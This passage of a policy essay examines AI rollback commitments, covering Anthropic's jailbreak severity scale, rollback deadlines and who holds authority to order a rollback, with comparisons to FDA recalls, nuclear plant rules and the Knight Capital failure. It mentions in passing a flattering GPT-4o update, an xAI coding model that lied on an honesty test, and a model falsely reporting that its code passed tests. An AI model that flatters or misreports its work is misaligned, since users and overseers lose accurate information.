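They then add the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak is much worse in combination with other open findings. The first is in effect a single-event trigger, since one output can be enough even if the technique is narrow and unreliable.

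In Anthropic's worked examples, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly. Finding it today would not help them, because every scanner detects it.

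The scale resembles the break-even rule. Capability gain and breadth indicate how much harm a jailbreak could do, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability indicate how likely someone is to do it. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so the total is a crude estimate of *p* × *H*. The scale omits the cost of a rollback, which a developer would have to supply separately.

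Capability gain is particularly useful for deciding on a rollback, because moving users back to the previous model would achieve little if that model could give attackers the same help. But assessors compare the jailbroken model with every widely available tool, not specifically with the fallback, and the available tools change over time. If a rival releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak could drop from CJS-3 to CJS-0 without anyone fixing it. A developer could defend the lower rating by arguing that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, but one company's carelessness would then release the others from their duty to act. The technique in Amazon's report, which started the dispute with the government, would probably rate CJS-0, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

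A technique's discoverability score can rise quickly. It is zero while a trusted researcher keeps the technique secret and reaches the maximum once someone posts it online. A rollback commitment that relies on the scale should therefore require a new assessment whenever a technique leaks.

### "Upon confirmation of severity"

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published shortly before the full draft of the scale, commits the company to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity" for the most severe class of jailbreaks. It sets out no particular response for the lower levels.

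The most severe class may also be narrower than CJS-4. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The four criteria don't measure whether anyone is using a jailbreak, so the public prompt that rates CJS-4 might not qualify for the most severe class until an attack was under way, when a rollback would be too late to prevent the first harm.

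"Preliminary mitigations" need not include a rollback. Anthropic could instead block some accounts or adjust a safety classifier, and either might be better than a rollback, but an outsider can't tell from the promise which to expect. "Immediately begin" sets no deadline for finishing. "Confirmation" is the most uncertain term, because Anthropic doesn't say who confirms the severity or how long they may take. It is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should get reports read sooner but shouldn't speed up the decision that follows.

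Suppose a jailbreak report arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Testers reproduce the jailbreak by noon on Saturday, but the people who decide on severity don't meet to confirm that it is severe until 10 a.m. on Monday. If the first mitigation starts a minute later, Anthropic has kept its promise, even though 64 hours have passed since the report. Under a stronger promise, Anthropic would set a deadline for confirming severity and treat the jailbreak as severe if nobody had decided by then. Some reports would turn out to be exaggerated, so the automatic response could be a restriction that staff can easily lift.

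### Who should grade, and on what evidence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading reports about their own models. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and even he finds that they dispute severity, set the timetable for repairs alone and don't guarantee that they will act. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate how serious a successful attack is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a published rubric and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders would have to sign off any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened. Outside researchers who are paid or praised for severe findings will tend to overrate them, which is a reason to separate the grader from the finder as well as from the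 developer.

CNAS would give the task to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Their criteria would overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for one question, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak to requiring verified identity or cutting off public access. The proposal doesn't specify which response each severity grade requires, so it too leaves open which grades create a duty to act. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of trying to write rules for the whole industry, although it agrees that the disputed jailbreak was "minor" at most.

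Experience in software security is a reason to be cautious about using any such grade as a trigger. Companies have long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the US government used these scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies, then replaced them with a decision procedure because the scores ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected machine. It cites research which found that choosing flaws to repair by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. The same objection applies to jailbreaks, because an identical technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft also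 holds that severity depends on the consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation, to own the scale. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. Assessors score capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three, and combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers little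 can't get the top rating just because it is easy to use and well known. The framework strongly resembles the CJS, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that one grew out of the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari describes its purpose as helping organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first, which a company could do without committing to any rollback.

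### How the FDA classifies recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades recalls by the harm a product is likely to do to people. Its recall rules, in Part 7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define three classes:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
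- **Class III:** the product is not likely to harm anyone's health.

The FDA, not the manufacturer, assigns the recall class, based on a health hazard evaluation by a committee of FDA scientists. The committee considers whether injuries have already occurred, how serious and how likely further harm is, and what the immediate and long-term consequences would be. It also looks separately at groups such as children and surgical patients, with particular attention to those at greatest risk.

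The rules expressly allow the manufacturer to start a recall before the FDA has finished its evaluation, but under Anthropic's promise, severity must be confirmed before the response. An AI developer could follow the FDA's sequence by starting a rollback on credible evidence and letting outsiders grade the incident afterwards. The grade would determine how thoroughly the developer must check that the faulty version is gone, and whether that version may return.

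Grading by harm also covers faults that don't involve jailbreaks. The flattering GPT-4o would have no CJS level, since nobody had to bypass a safeguard to get flattery. An evaluation modeled on the FDA's would begin with the people most at risk, such as someone the model encouraged to stop taking a medicine. An average over all users would have hidden the danger to these few, because most users found the fault merely annoying.

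The FDA's approach works best for AI faults that harm the user directly. Doctors can often trace an injury to a drug or device, and the manufacturer can count the units it sold, but a jailbreak may do harm months later through an attack that nobody connects with the model. A scale like the CJS is more useful for misuse because the developer has to judge the danger before anyone is hurt.

### Carve-outs

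O'Brien and colleagues would exempt an approved list of customers who can't safely lose a model at short notice. The break-even rule supports this in some cases, because *C* is much larger for a hospital that uses the model to sort emergency calls than for someone drafting a birthday speech. But *H* also differs between customers and depends on the kind of fault.

A hospital with verified staff can keep a version that is vulnerable to jailbreaks at little extra risk, because the danger comes from malicious users. But a hospital may be the worst place to leave a model that malfunctions, since an agent that deletes files without instruction would do more damage there than almost anywhere else. A sensible exemption from rollback would therefore apply only to misuse, list the customers by name and expire after a fixed time unless someone renews it. Those customers also need a fallback for malfunctions,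 agreed beforehand.

Exemptions that a developer claims afterwards are more troubling. Gallagher, describing findings by the watchdog group the Midas Project, writes that xAI published a safety framework in August 2025 with an unusually clear commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI reportedly said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

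xAI's reasoning has some merit. A programmer mainly needs code that works, and a general test of honesty may predict little about whether a model can write it. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as programming models often do. A model that falsely reports that its code has passed every test could also do damage. Whichever side is right, xAI could have limited the threshold to general-purpose assistants when it wrote the framework, and critics could then have objected before the release. An exemption added only after a model has failed makes the threshold worthless as a commitment, even if the exemption is reasonable.

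The limit applied to release, but a rollback trigger could be treated the same way. Gallagher also reports that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. (She calls this its honesty rate, but presumably means its rate of lying.) On a test of a thousand questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 49% can't reliably show that a model's true rate is below the limit. A developer could require a clear margin below the limit, or repeat the test on new questions.

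In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Outsiders can't show that a developer is wrong to use an exemption if it depends on something nobody can measure.

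A developer can prevent most disputes over which versions a trigger covers by stating that its triggers cover every deployed version unless the commitment names an exception. Where the wording is unclear, the developer should act as if the trigger applies until someone outside the company decides otherwise. This will occasionally force a rollback the developer never intended, but it can avoid that by naming the exception before releasing the model.

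## Deadlines for starting and finishing a rollback

Once a trigger has been met, the developer needs to know how long it has to act. A deadline of "within 24 hours" is incomplete unless it also specifies when the 24 hours begin and what must have happened by the time they end.

### Five intervals

The time between a fault and the end of a rollback has several parts, and each is slow for its own reasons.

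| Interval | Begins when | Ends when | Typical cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The fault reaches users | Someone at the company learns of it | Weak monitoring; unread reports |
| Decision | Someone learns of the fault | A person with authority orders the rollback | Disputes about severity; absent managers |
| Initiation | The order goes out | The first users move to the earlier version | No machines ready for that version |
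| Completion | The first users move | No user gets answers from the faulty version | Gradual switching; partners' platforms |
| Notification | Someone learns of the fault | Customers, authorities and the public know | Legal review; fear of bad publicity |

A company that promises to finish a rollback "within a day of starting" has set no limit on how long it may take to decide whether to start one. Outsiders still can't measure how long that decision took for any of the faults of 2025.

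Notification runs alongside the other intervals and needs its own deadlines. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company that cuts the number of prompts customers may send tells them by email and through its API portal. It also discusses fallbacks with safety-critical customers who weren't already exempt from the cut, and informs government agencies and industry partners. A warning can prevent harm that a rollback can't, because someone who learns that yesterday's medical advice came from a faulty model can still ask a doctor. But announcing a jailbreak that still works would attract more attackers, so a developer may reasonably tell regulators within hours and the public only after the rollback.

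### When the clock starts

Suppose a company has promised to complete any rollback within 36 hours. A fault reaches users at 9 a.m. on Monday, and an employee reads a credible report of it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. By 9 p.m. that day, the company has confirmed that the fault is severe and ordered a rollback, which finishes at 9 p.m. on Thursday.

| The 36 hours start when | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
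| The fault reaches users | 84 hours | 48 hours late |
| Anyone at the company learns of it | 36 hours | Just on time |
| The company confirms its severity | 24 hours | 12 hours early |

A deadline that runs from the start of the fault comes closest to what users experience, and gives the company a reason to improve its monitoring. But the company can miss that deadline before it knows that anything is wrong. Anthropic had misrouted Claude requests for about three weeks before it opened an investigation, so no rollback procedure could have met a 36-hour deadline that ran from the first misrouted request. The time since the fault began is probably more useful as a figure to publish after each incident than as a deadline.

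If the clock starts when anyone at the company learns of the fault, the company has to define "learns", because a support worker may forward a complaint without realising that it describes a dangerous fault. Starting the clock only when managers learn of the fault would be worse, since staff could delay the deadline by not telling them. One solution is to start the clock when a credible report arrives at a monitored address, with the time recorded automatically. The company then couldn't delay the deadline by leaving the report unread, although it would still have to define "credible" in advance.

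The date when a company confirms a problem's severity is the easiest starting point to prove, but the company can delay confirming it, as Anthropic could under its promise on jailbreaks. A company could keep the deadline that runs from confirmation and add a second that runs from the first credible report, with the earlier one applying.

### Counting the harm

The intervals matter because users keep meeting the fault while they run. If the rate of harm is constant,

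> exposure = harmful interactions per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to execute)

where execution covers both initiation and completion. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a fault makes one in 100,000 harmful. (These figures are invented, too.) That gives 1,000 harmful conversations a day. With the times in the example above, 2 days to detect, half a day to decide and 1 day to execute, the exposure is 1,000 × 3.5 = 3,500.

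Halving the detection time would prevent 1,000 harmful conversations, compared with 500 for halving the execution time and 250 for halving the decision time. The company should therefore look first at its monitoring, unless speeding up the decision is much easier. It often is, because a faster decision may need only a clearer rule about who decides, whereas better monitoring needs new tests and faster execution needs spare machines.

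The formula counts every user as exposed until the last one has moved. If engineers move users at a steady rate over the day, execution adds only about 500 harmful conversations, and the total falls to 3,000. Halving the execution time then prevents 250 harmful conversations, the same as halving the decision time.

Assuming a constant rate also underestimates the number of harmful conversations when a jailbreak is spreading online. If they start at 1,000 a day and the rate doubles daily, about 14,900 occur over 3.5 days. Cutting the decision time from twelve hours to six then prevents about 2,600 of them, about ten times as many as at a constant 1,000 a day, because the hours removed come at the end, when the rate is highest. A commitment could reasonably set shorter deadlines for techniques that are already public.

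### A partial fix while the rollback proceeds

Developers can often reduce harm before they remove the faulty version, for example by adding an instruction to the system prompt or tightening a filter. Suppose such a fix removes 70% of the harm and takes effect as soon as the company orders the rollback. The fault then causes 300 harmful conversations instead of 1,000 during the day of execution, and the total falls from 3,500 to 2,800. This prevents 700 harmful conversations, compared with 500 if the company halved the execution time instead.

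If staff could apply the fix as soon as they learned of the fault, without waiting for a decision on the rollback, the total would fall to 2,450:

> 1,000 × 2 + 300 × 0.5 + 300 × 1 = 2,450

The saving of 1,050 is slightly more than the company would save by halving its detection time. This is a good reason to let duty staff apply easily reversible restrictions before anyone has determined how severe the fault is.

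A partial fix reduces the harm but may also make finishing the rollback seem less urgent. If 300 harmful conversations a day continue after the fix, a rollback that takes more than about 3.3 days allows more of them during execution than a one-day rollback without the fix. The completion deadline should therefore keep running after a partial fix. The company also needs to measure whether the fix removes 70% of harmful conversations.

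### How nuclear plants use deadlines

Nuclear operators have worked with this kind of deadline for decades. Every US reactor has technical specifications, which are operating rules that form part of its licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model specifications for plants to adapt, including *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for reactors designed by Westinghouse. The rules bind a plant through its licence, not through the model, because only laws, regulations, licences and orders are binding, according to the front matter of the previous edition, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2012).

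The specifications combine three elements. A *limiting condition for operation* is the minimum the plant needs to run safely, such as a certain number of working pumps. A *required action* is what operators must do when the plant falls below that minimum, and a *completion time* is how long they have to do it. For example, a plant must shut down within 12 hours if none of its emergency diesel generators is available, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*.

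In one of the NRC's worked examples, a pump fails and operators have seven days to repair it. If they don't, they must bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours and to cold shutdown within 36. In hot standby the chain reaction can no longer sustain itself, but the cooling water is still at about 350°F (177°C) or more. In cold shutdown the water is at about 200°F (93°C) or less. Both deadlines run from the same moment, so operators have 36 hours in total, not 42. A crew that reaches hot standby after 3 hours has 33 left to reach cold shutdown, and a crew that reaches it late gets no extra time.

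The time allowed depends on the danger:

| What has gone wrong | What operators must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the cooling system exceeds its safety limit while the reactor is in standby or shut down | Bring it back within the limit | 5 minutes |
| The reactor is too close to restarting its chain reaction | Start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons | 15 minutes |
| The core exceeds a safety limit during operation | Return within the limit and reach hot standby | 1 hour |
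| One control rod is out of line with its group | Reduce power to 75% or less | 2 hours |
| One pump has failed (worked example) | Repair it | 7 days |

The boron rule is an initiation deadline, since it limits only when the action starts. The others are completion deadlines.

Nobody can list every combination of failures, so the specifications include a default rule, LCO (limiting condition for operation) 3.0.3. It applies when a plant doesn't meet a limiting condition and the specifications provide no action for the case, or when operators haven't completed the action provided. Operators must start shutting down the plant within 1 hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown (an intermediate state) within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. They may stop if they correct the fault on the way. An older version, also published by the NRC, required hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown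 within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30. The total is the same, but operators now have six more hours to reach hot standby.

The NRC's explanation of the rule for another reactor design describes the first hour as time to prepare. It also rules out using the deadlines as an "operational convenience", that is, voluntarily switching off backup equipment because the rule allows some time without it. An AI developer could misuse a rollback deadline in the same way by releasing a version it suspects is faulty and relying on the 36 hours to deal with any trouble.

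### Why operators can't easily delay the clock

A completion time normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant doesn't meet a limiting condition. This determination could have the same weakness as a developer's confirmation of severity, but the specifications also require tests at fixed intervals, some as short as 12 hours. If operators miss a test, the plant counts as failing the condition the test was meant to check, so they can't prevent the completion time from starting by skipping the test.

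Nuclear plant operators who discover a missed test get a grace period of 24 hours or the test's normal interval, whichever is longer, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. In setting the 24 hours, NRC staff considered plant conditions, planning, available personnel, the time the test takes and how much the delay matters for safety. AI developers could justify deadlines similarly, by timing a practice rollback and comparing that time with the harm that would build up during it.

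The NRC also limits how far a series of failures can extend the deadline. If a second pump fails during the first repair, the original seven-day clock continues, and the default rule also applies because two pumps are out. Repairing the first pump may give operators up to 24 more hours to repair the second, but the second may never be out for more than seven days. A plant with two kinds of equipment could in theory alternate between failures forever without meeting its limiting conditions, so the specifications require the plant to cap the total time. An AI developer could similarly release one patch after another, discover a new fault in each and restart the clock every time. A single deadline should cover the whole episode until users have a sound version.

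Some plants may calculate a longer completion time, up to 30 days, based on the risk of continuing to operate. They must recalculate it when plant conditions change. If the time already used exceeds the new limit, the shutdown deadlines start.

### Deadlines that only require a report

Financial firms and car makers also face fixed deadlines, but for reporting problems to an authority. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the time limits. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

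Suppose a bank learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday. If it classifies the incident as major at 11 a.m., its notice is due at 3 p.m. If it does so at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, it has only one hour, because the notice is due within 24 hours of the bank learning of the incident. If it waits until 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the notice is due at 1 p.m. that day, 52 hours after the bank learned of the incident. A firm that classifies an incident late avoids the 24-hour limit because the regulation gives it four hours after the classification and sets no deadline for the classification itself.

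A supervisor can at least work out most of the delays from the dates a firm must report. The first notice must include when the firm detected the incident and when it classified it. An intermediate report, due within 72 hours of the first notice, adds when the incident occurred and when normal service resumed, if it has. A final report, due within a month of the intermediate report, covers the cause and when the firm dealt with it. The European Commission says the time limits balance the authorities' need for speed against firms' need for time to gather accurate information, and it kept the first notice short for that reason. If a deadline falls on a weekend, some firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks and trading venues can't do so for the first notice or the intermediate report.

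The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives US car makers longer. A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after it or the agency determines that the defect is related to safety. If some details aren't available by then, the manufacturer may submit them later. The deadline again depends on a decision that the manufacturer can delay, but its report must include a chronology of the events behind that decision, with the dates on which it received warranty claims and field reports. An investigator can then check whether the company had the evidence long before it made the decision.

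The length of such deadlines has long been disputed. Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied for NHTSA to a request from the truck maker International Harvester to change the five-day limit, which was still in the 2020 edition. NHTSA was less sure about a related deadline, for telling dealers about a defect. It first proposed five days after the report to the agency, then in 1999 proposed not to specify a time, according to its *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2005).

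| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | What may continue after a timely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC default rule | Operators find that it applies | Start within 1 hour; cold shutdown within 37 | No power generation until the fault is corrected |
| EU financial incidents | The firm classifies the incident or becomes aware of it | First notice within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 of awareness | The faulty service |
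| US vehicle defects | The manufacturer or agency determines that the defect affects safety | Report within 5 working days | Use of the cars already sold |

A reporting deadline doesn't itself require a company to take a faulty product out of use. A bank can file all its reports on time while its faulty software keeps running, and a car maker can report a brake defect on the fifth day while its customers keep driving. Other rules may restrict them, and a separate section of the vehicle rules prohibits dealers from selling new defective cars. An AI developer that adopted only a reporting deadline could likewise meet it without moving any users to an earlier version. Reports are still useful, because without dated records nobody can check whether a developer met its operating deadlines.

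### The case for and against fixed deadlines

The main reason to fix deadlines in advance is that delays are easy to justify one at a time. Engineers want another test, managers want to hear from a large customer, and each request may be sensible, but together they can take a week. Fixed deadlines also encourage preparation, because a company that has promised to move every user back within 24 hours must find out beforehand whether it has enough machines.

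One objection to deadlines is that a hurried change may add faults. Engineers racing a deadline may skip the tests that would have shown that the earlier version no longer works with the current filters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guards against haste by defining "immediately", when used as a completion time, as "without delay and in a controlled manner". The NRC's *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006) sought comments on using risk assessments to set some of the conditions that lead to urgent shutdowns. Another proposal described by the NRC would let plants stop at hot shutdown for short repairs, usually two or three days, instead of continuing to cold shutdown, provided that operators assess and manage the risk.

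Rushing a rollback is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it risks causing through a new fault. In the chatbot example, finishing the rollback in 12 hours instead of 24 prevents 500 harmful conversations. Suppose a new fault would cause 3,500 harmful conversations, as many as the original fault. Rushing is then worthwhile if it raises the probability of a new fault by less than 500 / 3,500, or about 14 percentage points. If a partial fix has already removed 70% of the harm, rushing prevents only 150 harmful conversations, and the limit falls to about 4 points. The objection to rushing is therefore weak before a partial fix is working and much stronger afterwards.

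A team may also use all the time a deadline allows, taking 24 hours for a rollback it could have finished in 6. Publishing actual rollback times would discourage this, and so would adding "as early as possible" to the fixed limit, as the EU does for the first notice about a financial incident.

I think fixed deadlines are better than a promise to act "promptly", mainly because a developer can allow for the risk of haste when it sets a deadline, whereas nobody can hold it to a promise with no time limit. But a single deadline for the whole rollback, if short enough for the first measures, is likely to be too short for a careful switch to another model. If it is long enough for the switch, users face the full harm for most of that time.

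### Staged deadlines

A developer can avoid that choice by setting a short deadline for a measure that is easy to undo and a longer one for the full rollback. Nuclear operators use similarly staggered deadlines when a control rod is out of line. They have one hour either to confirm that they could still shut the reactor down safely or to start adding boron, and two hours to reduce power. They repeat the shutdown check every 12 hours and have five days to redo the safety analysis for running with the rod out of line. If they complete these steps and some further checks, the plant can keep operating at reduced power.

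For the chatbot, the stages could look like this, with all times measured from the first credible report. The hours are an illustration, and a developer would need shorter ones for a fault that could kill many people.

| Deadline | What must have happened | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | A restriction removes most of the harm | The developer switches off the affected feature |
| 12 hours | The company has decided whether the fault is severe | The fault counts as severe |
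| 16 hours | The first users have moved to the earlier version | The developer stops new conversations with the faulty version |
| 36 hours | No user gets answers from the faulty version | The developer withdraws the model until the rollback is complete |

The last column matters most because, without a consequence for missing the deadline, a developer that missed its 36-hour deadline would have broken its promise but could still leave users with the faulty version for another month. In the nuclear rules, a missed deadline leads to a stricter requirement, and the final requirement is to shut down the reactor. Withdrawal is harsh on customers who depend on the model, so a company might allow one extension, for a fixed number of hours, if tests show that the restriction is holding and someone records the reason in writing.

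The comparison with reactors is imperfect because engineers know in advance that cold shutdown is safer than full power, while a developer can't assume that an earlier model is safer than the current one. The developer has to test the earlier model for the fault before the 16-hour deadline. If it fails, there is nothing to roll back to, and the deployed model should go out of service. Restrictions can also do damage, as Anthropic's limit on message length did, so developers should test the ones they are likely to use before they need them.

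If the restriction in the example took the full four hours and again removed 70% of the harm, the exposure would be about 2,570 instead of 3,500. But 2,000 of those harmful conversations take place before anyone at the company knows about the fault, so a deadline that starts with a report cannot prevent them. If the company also tested the model every 12 hours and the test reliably recognised the fault, at most 500 harmful conversations would take place before detection, and the total would fall to under 1,100.

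## Who has the authority to order a rollback

A twelve-hour deadline for deciding on a rollback is useful only if someone at the company has the authority to decide in that time. O'Brien and colleagues want every developer's response plan to define that authority explicitly, but they don't specify how to divide it. A developer can give it to software that follows a preset rule, to the engineer on duty, to a named executive, or to a committee or board.

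### Four arrangements

| Who decides | Speed | Information | Pressure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what the software measures | None at the moment of decision, but managers may set the limit too high beforehand | Misses faults that nobody measured; reacts to false alarms |
| Engineer on duty | Minutes | Error records and live traffic; little about customers or contracts | Fear of blame for an expensive interruption | Waits for permission, or acts on a wrong diagnosis |
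| Named executive | Minutes to hours | Summaries from staff; knows the customers and the costs | Revenue, launch dates, having approved the release | Is out of reach, or defends the earlier decision |
| Committee or board | Hours to days | The widest expertise, mostly second-hand | Loyalty to the company and to one another | Meets too late, or each member waits for another to object |

Only an automatic rule is fast enough for some dangers. Once a model has sent someone instructions for a pathogen, nobody can take them back, so O'Brien and colleagues would let a filter block such text without human approval. They regard the theft of a model's weights as similarly irreversible. But an automatic cut-off would also warn an intruder, and security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who he is and what he wants.

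The engineer on duty can respond to a fault that no rule covers, and she sees the error records herself. But she may not know that a hospital using the system has no fallback, and she could lose her job if a broken dashboard leads her to interrupt a service with hundreds of millions of users.

A named executive can weigh the harm a rollback would do to users such as a hospital against the harm from the fault, but only if the executive can be reached in time. Naming deputies helps. If each of three people can be reached within 15 minutes 90% of the time, and their absences are independent, the chance that none of them can be reached in that time is one in a thousand. A harder problem is that the executive may have approved the faulty version, as OpenAI's management did with the GPT-4o update, so ordering a rollback would mean admitting the mistake.

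The pressure to leave a model running also grows with time. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to shut down a model once customers depend on it.

A committee can include lawyers, security staff and outside experts, so one manager's desire to meet a launch date has less influence. However, a committee is hard to assemble at night. Preparation can speed up any human decision. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot.

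A developer can divide authority over a rollback. It could let software apply restrictions, let the engineer on duty order a rollback, and let a committee decide whether to redeploy the faulty version. The developer can't safely wait until a fault appears to assign these roles.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, made that mistake with a trading program. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, and it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the case in detail. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.)

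Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares the router had traded and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

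In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg but reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

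The first warnings came on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

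Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts at the opening, so detection was not the main delay. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring program didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

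Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This rollback spread the fault, because Power Peg was still on those servers and further customer orders activated it.

Disconnecting Knight's router, SMARS, would have stopped the unwanted orders whichever code was causing them. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents and none for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. Knight's technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The firm had an automatic shutdown that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing comparable.

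Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so a 15-minute call to get an executive's permission would have cost about $150 million. That is a strong reason to let software or the engineer on duty disconnect a fast-moving system, but a much weaker reason to let one tired engineer choose the repair. An engineer can order a disconnection after seeing that something is badly wrong, but choosing a version to restore requires a correct diagnosis, which Knight's staff didn't have. An AI developer could therefore let one engineer switch off a model immediately, but require a second to confirm that the earlier version is sound before anyone restores it. This check can be quick if the developer has already tested that version for the fault.

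Knight's case is unusually clear because every unwanted trade left a record and a price. With a chatbot, the duty engineer may have only a few disturbing transcripts, and won't know how many other conversations had the same problem.

### What brokers must have in place

The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. The rule has several parts:

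- **Financial limits:** controls must prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits.
- **Erroneous orders:** controls must also prevent orders that are wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.
- **Written procedures:** the broker must document its controls and supervisory procedures, and keep a written description of them.
- **Review:** the broker must review at least once a year whether they work.
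- **Certification:** the chief executive must certify each year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

The rule relies on automatic controls to act in time and makes the chief executive answerable for them. It doesn't name a role that must disconnect a faulty system. The SEC inferred from the broader duty to have reasonably designed controls and procedures that guidance on disconnection was needed.

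The chief executive's certification was a weak safeguard at Knight. In March 2012 he certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to him. An AI company's chief executive could likewise certify that rollback authority is in place without knowing whether anyone on the night shift has it.

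Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It tightened controls on that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

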